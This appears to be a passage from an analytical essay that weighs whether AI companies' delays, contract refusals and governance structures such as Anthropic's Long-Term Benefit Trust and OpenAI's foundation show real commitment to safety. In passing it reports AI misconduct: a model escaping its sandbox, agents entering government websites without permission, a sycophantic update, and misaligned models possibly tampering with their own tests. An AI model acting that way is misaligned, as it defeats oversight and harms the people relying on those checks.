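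Suppose, using invented figures, that a company loses $500 million in sales by withholding a model for two months. If the publicity later brings in an extra $200 million, the company has given up $300 million. If it brings in $600 million, the company has made $100 million by waiting, and a company that cared nothing for safety would have done the same. The decision to wait may be just as sincere when it is profitable, but outsiders can no longer use it to distinguish a responsible company from an opportunist.

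The announcement is better evidence of the model's abilities. A company with a mediocre model would embarrass itself by calling the model dangerously capable and then letting dozens of expert organisations try it.

Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from restraint that does nothing for sales, such as the safeguards on Fable 5. When the safeguards send a programmer's innocent security question to a weaker model, the programmer may try a competitor. Anthropic risks losing customers this way for as long as the safeguards stay on, and gets little publicity for it.

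### The Pentagon's contract

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the best evidence that it will accept a serious loss. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million and did not object to military work in general. But it wanted written promises that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that the department refused and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic did not give way, and the department carried out the threat.

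The $200 million contract was a small part of the sacrifice, equal to only about 2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Huxiu puts at $9 billion at the end of 2025. The designation was a much bigger threat because it could drive away every company that works for the Pentagon and wants to avoid trouble. Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. It had a reason to make the damage sound large, since it was asking the court to block those actions. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that some investors also saw the conflict as a major threat to the company and complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about it.

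The courts have so far disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

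The public mostly reacted well. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two conditions. Anthropic's revenue then grew greatly. A cynic could therefore call the refusal excellent marketing.

It is hard to believe that the decision itself was opportunistic. Anthropic could not have known that the public would take its side, and it knew that the government was threatening it with a penalty that could scare off its largest customers. It also had several chances to back down as the threat became more serious. An opportunistic company might have taken a stand at first to please its staff, but it would probably have agreed to compromise wording once billions of dollars were at risk.

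OpenAI's behaviour gives some idea of what another company would have done. It announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so it did not simply sell what Anthropic had refused to sell. But Altman later admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it.

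The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money and make a powerful enemy over two uses of its models that its leaders and staff find repugnant. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down its research to reduce a risk that many of its customers doubt, which is a different kind of sacrifice and would help its competitors more directly.

Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies got much less attention than the contract, although it may have cost more. Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The ban is consistent with Anthropic's principles, but it also protects its business, because it makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude by training their own models on its answers.

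### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two steps that slowed Anthropic's research. Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

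Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The next generation needed better alignment (training a model to do what people intend) and better protection against theft of its weights, and Anthropic wanted time to provide both. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

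The cost in lost sales is harder to estimate. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks, but it can keep selling its existing models, so it loses only the revenue the new one would have added. If the new model would have increased revenue by 10%, the delay would cost roughly $800 million, which Anthropic's cash reserves can easily cover. The company had also just raised $81 billion in its share sale, according to the Associated Press, so the announcement could no longer reduce what new investors paid.

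One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered if Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone inside would expose it. A false statement this specific would be risky, but a company can delay one stage of training while keeping its chips and researchers fully occupied.

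Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the two steps would delay very powerful AI. In the model used by his forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project, the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it recurs with every new model. Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

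*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Though easy to reverse, these reassignments may be a bigger sacrifice than the delay, because good researchers are scarcer than money at a company this rich.

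### Why not sixty days?

In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it. Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long.

A simple example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a company's current model doubles the pace of its research, and a new one would triple it. During a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of ordinary research with the old model instead of the 42 it could have done with the new one. The new model then needs just under five days to make up the missing 14 days' worth, so the wait delays the company by that much. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 20 to 30. Lifland also finds a large gap using a much more detailed model. He estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and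 the automation of office work by three and a half to five.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He calculates that Anthropic is offering humanity only 84 extra days, even assuming that six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and that no progress occurs during each wait. He thinks anyone who may be about to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

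Amodei would reply that a company that stops alone only lets someone else take the lead. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he described the 14-day wait as an experiment and a "first small step" that Anthropic may lengthen, and said that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. Trying out a rule before asking governments to impose it has some merit, because nobody has yet had to decide exactly which research counts as improving future models.

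Yet this doesn't explain why the experiment should last 14 days and not 30. If Anthropic leads by a few months, it could wait a month and probably still be ahead. It may fear that longer waits would add up from one model to the next, or it may think its lead is smaller than outsiders suppose. It may also already test each new model for about two weeks before relying on it, in which case the promise changes very little.

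Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind such steps. He writes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, that this draws other companies into both races, and that even Anthropic's idea of the "top" is woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent from second place. If so, a longer delay would weaken Anthropic's influence without ending it.

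Häggström and Mowshowitz mainly ask whether Anthropic is doing enough, and someone could agree with them and still believe the company is sincere. But Amodei considers 60 days reasonable for everyone, and Anthropic has chosen to bear only 14 by itself. That difference is some evidence of how much it will give up alone.

The announcement may also have been useful to Anthropic, which was losing its oldest allies and so had more than usual to gain from a public act of caution. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic also gave up less by delaying than it would have a year earlier, because OpenAI had recently paused some of its own training.

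### The share price that morning

Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement. Reuters reported that they were up about 8% at $98.85 in early trading, and Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa ante el aplazamiento* (2026) said they reached $103, up 12% from the previous close of $91.88. If investors liked the delay, it may not have been a sacrifice.

The rise is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage. If they had thought that Anthropic would lose its place among the leaders by waiting six weeks, the shares would probably have fallen. The price doesn't show much more than that, because other news was affecting it at the same time, including rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The shares were also volatile. They had dipped below $83 the week before, so they had already risen by more than 10% in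 a few days without any announcement of a delay.

To measure the effect, a researcher would compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the day of each such announcement and average the results over many announcements, but there has been only one. Even a perfect measurement would show how investors reacted to the news, which may differ from what Anthropic expected when it decided on the delay. If investors keep rewarding such announcements, later delays will be weaker evidence of responsibility, because any company could raise its share price by announcing one.

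### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also widened its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training of its most advanced models and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

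These are real costs, and the monitoring will keep costing money long after the pause. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the August pause followed the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. Before the September pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had got into government websites without permission. Almost any company would stop and check its defences after such incidents, if only to limit its legal risk.

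OpenAI still deserves some credit for acting in August, when it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its framework's "critical" level for hacking. Companies often wait for firmer evidence when a threshold becomes inconvenient. However, the hold on GPT-6.1 was short, and by mid-November the public was using its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also said that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026. According to Huxiu, Altman said that going public would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. Staying private spares a company some pressure from shareholders, but it also lets the company avoid disclosing its accounts. A company can have several reasons for delaying a share sale.

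Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a similar delay. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Amodei's September call for a slower pace pointed in the right direction.

The table applies the four tests to each act.

| Act | What it cost | Would an opportunist have paid? | Can the company reverse it quietly? | Can outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | Perhaps the lead in chatbots, though few expected it to be worth much | Quite possibly, since Google held one back too | No, the time is gone | There was no promise to break |
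| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | About two months of general sales, less the value of publicity | Plausibly | No, a general release is public | Yes |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and billions more at risk | Probably not | Only in a secret agreement | Rarely, because military use is often classified |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Up to six weeks of the next model's extra sales | Possibly, under such heavy criticism | Yes, by starting early | Only with inside access |
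| Anthropic waits 14 days, 2026 | Several days of faster research per model | Probably, while the wait is so short | Yes | Only with inside access |
| OpenAI pauses training, 2026 | Weeks of training, and computing for monitoring | Probably, after an escape | Yes, by resuming | Only with inside access |

### Releases in a hurry

Hurried releases are a different kind of evidence from delays, because a company may delay a model partly to look responsible but would not rush its safety tests for that reason.

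The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. One employee said they had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It published the model's full safety report in August, almost three months after the launch.

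The tests found no catastrophic danger in GPT-4o, and the model does not seem to have caused catastrophic harm. But it matters that OpenAI set the launch date before the testing. If the testers had found something alarming on the sixth day, they would have had to persuade their bosses to cancel a launch that the whole company was expecting.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. The admission is strong evidence because it went against OpenAI's own interest. Also in April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months.

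Google released its chatbot Bard in early 2023, months after warning staff about the risk to the company's reputation. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and shares of Google's parent company fell by about 8% in a day. Google followed the same pattern in 2025, when it was late to publish its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic has faced the same pressure. In its February 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 4.6, the company disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used the model to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to tamper with its own tests, but it judged the risk to be low and released the model.

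## Corporate structures meant to protect the mission

In each of these cases, the company's own leaders decided whether to wait. A legal structure can give part of that decision to people who gain nothing from a launch, or protect leaders who want to wait from shareholders who don't. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such structures, built on the same legal form.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

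Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter now gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its first charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave it as humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Both phrases are broad enough to cover almost any decision the company might make.

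Delaware's statute does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. Suppose a board must decide whether to delay a model at a cost of $800 million. It could approve the delay because the model might harm people outside the company, or reject it because the company needs the money to stay at the frontier and do safety research there. Both decisions would almost certainly be lawful. A court must accept the directors' choice if they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Judges already hesitate to overrule directors on business matters, and here they would also have to weigh money against a risk to humanity.

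Under the statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so the people the company is supposed to benefit can't. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic the $2 million figure applies, so thousands of investors could bring a case, but few would go to court to make a company earn less.

Public benefit corporation status mostly permits directors to weigh the mission against profit, which matters most when someone wants to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an Associated Press story by Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit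 corporation could have refused. The status adds little to decisions about a particular model, because a conventional board can usually defend a six-week delay in its release as good for the company's long-term profits.

Benefit corporation status is also easy to give up. Since 2020, Delaware has let companies drop it by an ordinary majority shareholder vote. Musk's own AI company, xAI, began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status by May 2024. The public learned of this only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it.

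Anthropic accepts that its corporate form is not enough to protect its mission. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so.

### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI's original structure went much further. From 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled the business, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI warned investors to think of their investment as something like a donation.

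OpenAI's cap on investors' returns protected its mission less than it seemed to, because it did not limit the pressure to make money before returns reached the cap. An investor whose return was capped at a hundredfold, and whose stake had grown fivefold so far, wanted more profit as much as an investor in any other company. The cap only determined who would get any profits beyond it.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. Altman returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public,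 Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

No court had questioned the board's right to remove Sam Altman, but the board couldn't run OpenAI without the staff, who could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company itself. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale in doubt.

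This case does not show that such boards are always powerless. The directors gave almost no explanation, even to employees, and they had not prepared Microsoft or found a lasting replacement for Altman. An outside law firm later blamed a breakdown in trust and, according to OpenAI's summary of its findings, found that worries about product safety had not driven the decision. Staff might have behaved differently if the board had been stopping a dangerous launch and had told them so. In return for leaving, the directors also got Altman to agree to the investigation and to stay off the board, which he did not rejoin until March 2024.

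Still, the episode exposed a problem that better communication would not fix. The board was supposed to judge the outcome without a financial interest in it, but it needed the cooperation of employees who did have one, because their shares would be worth more if the company grew.

### The October 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the business in exchange for shares. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different deal, which removed the cap on returns and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27%.

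The attorneys general let the deal proceed on several conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can order changes to a model or halt its release.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

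The rule on safety questions is much stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law because it tells directors not to balance competing interests. It can also be enforced by an attorney general, who is neither a shareholder nor an employee. An attorney general can't judge every model but can ask the company difficult questions and go to court.

The foundation's independence is more doubtful. When the deal closed, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so to stop a risky release that they had approved there, they would have had to overrule themselves. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board.

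Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had taken his donations for a charity and turned them into a business. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the case proceeded. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The case therefore did little to settle when a donor can hold a company to its founding mission, and OpenAI kept its new structure.

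OpenAI's structure may change again. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI would at least have to ask them, whereas it designed its 2019 limits itself and by 2024 was proposing to remove them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

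Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also separates control from profit, but it relies on private trustees where OpenAI relies on a foundation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors and would gain the power to elect a majority as time passed or the company raised more money. Unlike most trusts, it serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who can claim its assets.

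The October 2026 prospectus kept the trust and added a rival power. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes together | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
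| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share that gives them more votes than all outside investors combined, however many new shares the company sells. The company's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

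If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to cast their share of the votes, those votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. A serious disagreement among the founders over safety could therefore let outside investors decide the outcome.

The trust does not fully control its majority on the board. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) says that the trust appoints four of the seven directors. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors by itself, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters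 story, says that Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but that Anthropic can use an exemption for companies under one holder's control, for which it qualifies because of the trust. The exemption therefore allows a founder to sit on a committee that can block the trust's choice of the seventh director.

Suppose management wants to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't order a delay, because Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They can advise against the release, and if their three directors won't listen, the trustees can replace them with people who will. If the founders' three directors favour the release, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with management, the board approves the release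 by four votes to three, and the trustees can't remove that director unless the committee agrees. If the seventh director sides with the trustees, the board can order a delay and even dismiss Dario Amodei.

Anthropic's safety policy lets the trustees demand outside reviews, and they may also gain some influence by learning about decisions early. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

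### Who can overrule the trust

In the first three years of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, critics worried mainly about investors. In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), from the AI Lab Watch project, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to publish it. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed terms.

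Under the terms NPR reports, ending the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' own 50.1% counted in that vote, it would be enough for a majority. But Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, and Mowshowitz both describe the founders and employees acting together to override the trust. Employees probably vote through their Class E shares, which exist for such special matters.

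Outside investors can no longer end the trust on their own, and any one founder can block its abolition. This gives better protection against Amazon, Google or a group of hedge funds pushing safety aside. It does much less to guard against the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, because they can abolish it if they all agree and their staff go along.

Tallarita told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". This would resemble the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, except that employees would hold a formal vote instead of threatening to resign. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. Those who joined for the mission may still vote for caution, and people with that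 much money can more easily afford to, but a long delay could cost them more than most people earn in a lifetime.

Some scholars consider the override a strength. Fried and Reiter (2026) argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because investors could terminate the trust. The title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board spent years fighting its owner, Unilever, over politics. Trustees without shares lose nothing if their bad judgement ruins a sound company, so somebody should be able to stop them. This is a fair worry about any guardian, but a guardian the company can dismiss for being too cautious will find it hard to be cautious when it matters. The listing has also moved much of the power to override the trust from investors to the founders.

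If the founders leave, the trust, which chooses its own members, would become the strongest single power at Anthropic. The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it, while the trust's share never expires. The board then divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so each year hostile shareholders could replace only some of the directors that shareholders elect.

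So the trustees' judgement matters a great deal. In late October, four of the five seats were filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four became known for work on AI safety, although they may be better able than a specialist to resist a famous chief executive.

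### The share offering

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR. The shares gave investors almost no control, so buyers must have either thought the trust would cost them little or expected enough growth not to mind.

The founders' votes are weak evidence of responsibility for a similar reason. Founders like to stay in charge whatever they plan to do, so an opportunist would have wanted the same 50.1%. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is better evidence, since an opportunist would gain little from giving strangers most of the board's seats, but the founders' new powers mean they have given up less control.

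Ortutay reported three days before the listing that experts thought the structure gave Anthropic "wide leeway" to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when the public benefit became costly. Gadinis said the trust had limited power to hold the company to its mission, because trustees who disagreed with the board would have to remove directors and might not be able to remove a majority. Anthropic said in its filing that it had designed the trust to give trustees enough independence to ensure the company strikes the balance "appropriately". It had declined to comment to Reuters in October.

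On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He said the money put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing. He has a point, but his promise can't reassure anyone who doubts him, because he and the other founders would help decide what is necessary. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that a better test for investors is whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

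The listing has one clear advantage for outsiders, who can learn more about the company. Gadinis expects a public company to disclose much more, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors ask questions. Much of what the public knows about the trust's weaknesses comes from the filings Anthropic had to make to sell shares.

### DeepMind and Etsy

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy after they sold the company to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for an independent legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

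DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned all the shares and paid for the research, and it had recently written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could threaten to leave, but few other employers could offer as much computing power. Founders are in a better position to get a binding promise before the owner has paid. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind has safety committees and many people who care about the risks, but no outside body can appoint its directors or halt a launch.

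Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, had relied on certification as a B Corp, a company that meets certain social and environmental standards. The nonprofit B Lab certified it in 2012, and Etsy went public in 2015. To keep the certification, it had to become a public benefit corporation, which at the time required approval from the holders of two-thirds of its shares.

By 2017 Etsy's share price had fallen well below its first-day level, and a hedge fund with about 2% of the company was demanding changes. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff over the following weeks. That November Etsy said it would let its B Corp certification lapse. The share price rose greatly over the next two years, so the investors who had pressed for the changes were probably satisfied.

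Becoming a public benefit corporation might not have saved Etsy's old priorities. Shareholders would still have elected the directors, and directors may balance all three interests in a way that pleases whoever elects them. Anthropic is much better protected from this pressure, because a hedge fund that bought 2% of its shares could not threaten anyone's seat on the board.

### Which structures can stop a decision

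These structures differ in whom they restrain as well as in how much.

| Structure | Effect on a risky release that management wants | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Permits directors to refuse | A majority of shareholders' votes |
| Anthropic's Class F share | None, but blocks outside investors from forcing a release | The founders, or time |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Delays it, or blocks it if the seventh director agrees | All seven founders, with a shareholder vote |
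| Staggered board, after the founders | None, but delays a takeover by shareholders | A change to the charter |
| OpenAI Foundation's power over directors | Can block it, if staff accept the new leaders | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general |
| OpenAI's safety and security committee | Can block it directly | OpenAI, after notifying the attorneys general |
| B Corp certification | None | The company, by letting it lapse |

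On paper, the strongest of these protections is the power of Kolter's committee at OpenAI to halt a release. That power also depends least on employees' cooperation. If a board dismisses a popular chief executive, hundreds of people have to keep working for someone they didn't choose, but halting a model only requires them to leave it unreleased for a while. Staff could still revolt, but few would resign over a month's delay to a product. The committee has not yet publicly overruled OpenAI's management, so nobody outside the company knows whether it would.

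A power that only delays may still be worth having. If Anthropic's trustees replaced their three directors over a dangerous model and then lost the vote, the public would learn that something was badly wrong, and regulators, customers and the remaining founders would have some time to respond. But the trustees would have to know enough about the model to object before its release, and most of what they know about it comes from Anthropic.

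## Outside evaluators and departing employees

Trustees and the public can learn more about a company if someone independent of its management examines it from the inside. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to staff and systems. The other main source of inside information is the company's own staff, who usually know more than any outside evaluator but have more to lose by talking.

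An evaluator's approval is useful evidence only if the evaluator would probably have withheld it from a worse company. Suppose an evaluator would clear a responsible company 90% of the time. If it would also clear an opportunist 80% of the time because it hopes to be invited back, its approval multiplies the odds that the company is responsible by only about 1.1. If it would clear an opportunist 10% of the time, its approval multiplies those odds by nine. How often it would clear an opportunist depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, what it may see, who can cut material from its report, and what happens after a bad finding.

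### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on these questions took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client, as a credit-rating agency might after giving a low rating.

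Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

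The repeat measurements showed that about 59% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors working under the old system had reported 7%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%.

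Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. Ordinary auditors reported falsely when their client was paying and largely stopped when it wasn't, so the false reports didn't come mainly from a few dishonest firms.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with the others, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. This makes sense, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, and it used these powers mainly against extreme offenders. Factories had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator might act on it. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

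The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It also depended on a quantity that a second team could remeasure. There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is safe, and two honest evaluators might well disagree. But that makes the evaluator's incentives more important, because a biased judgement is harder to catch than a false reading.

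### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A misaligned model could do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Some risks also depend on how well the developer monitors its models, which nobody can find out by testing the model alone.

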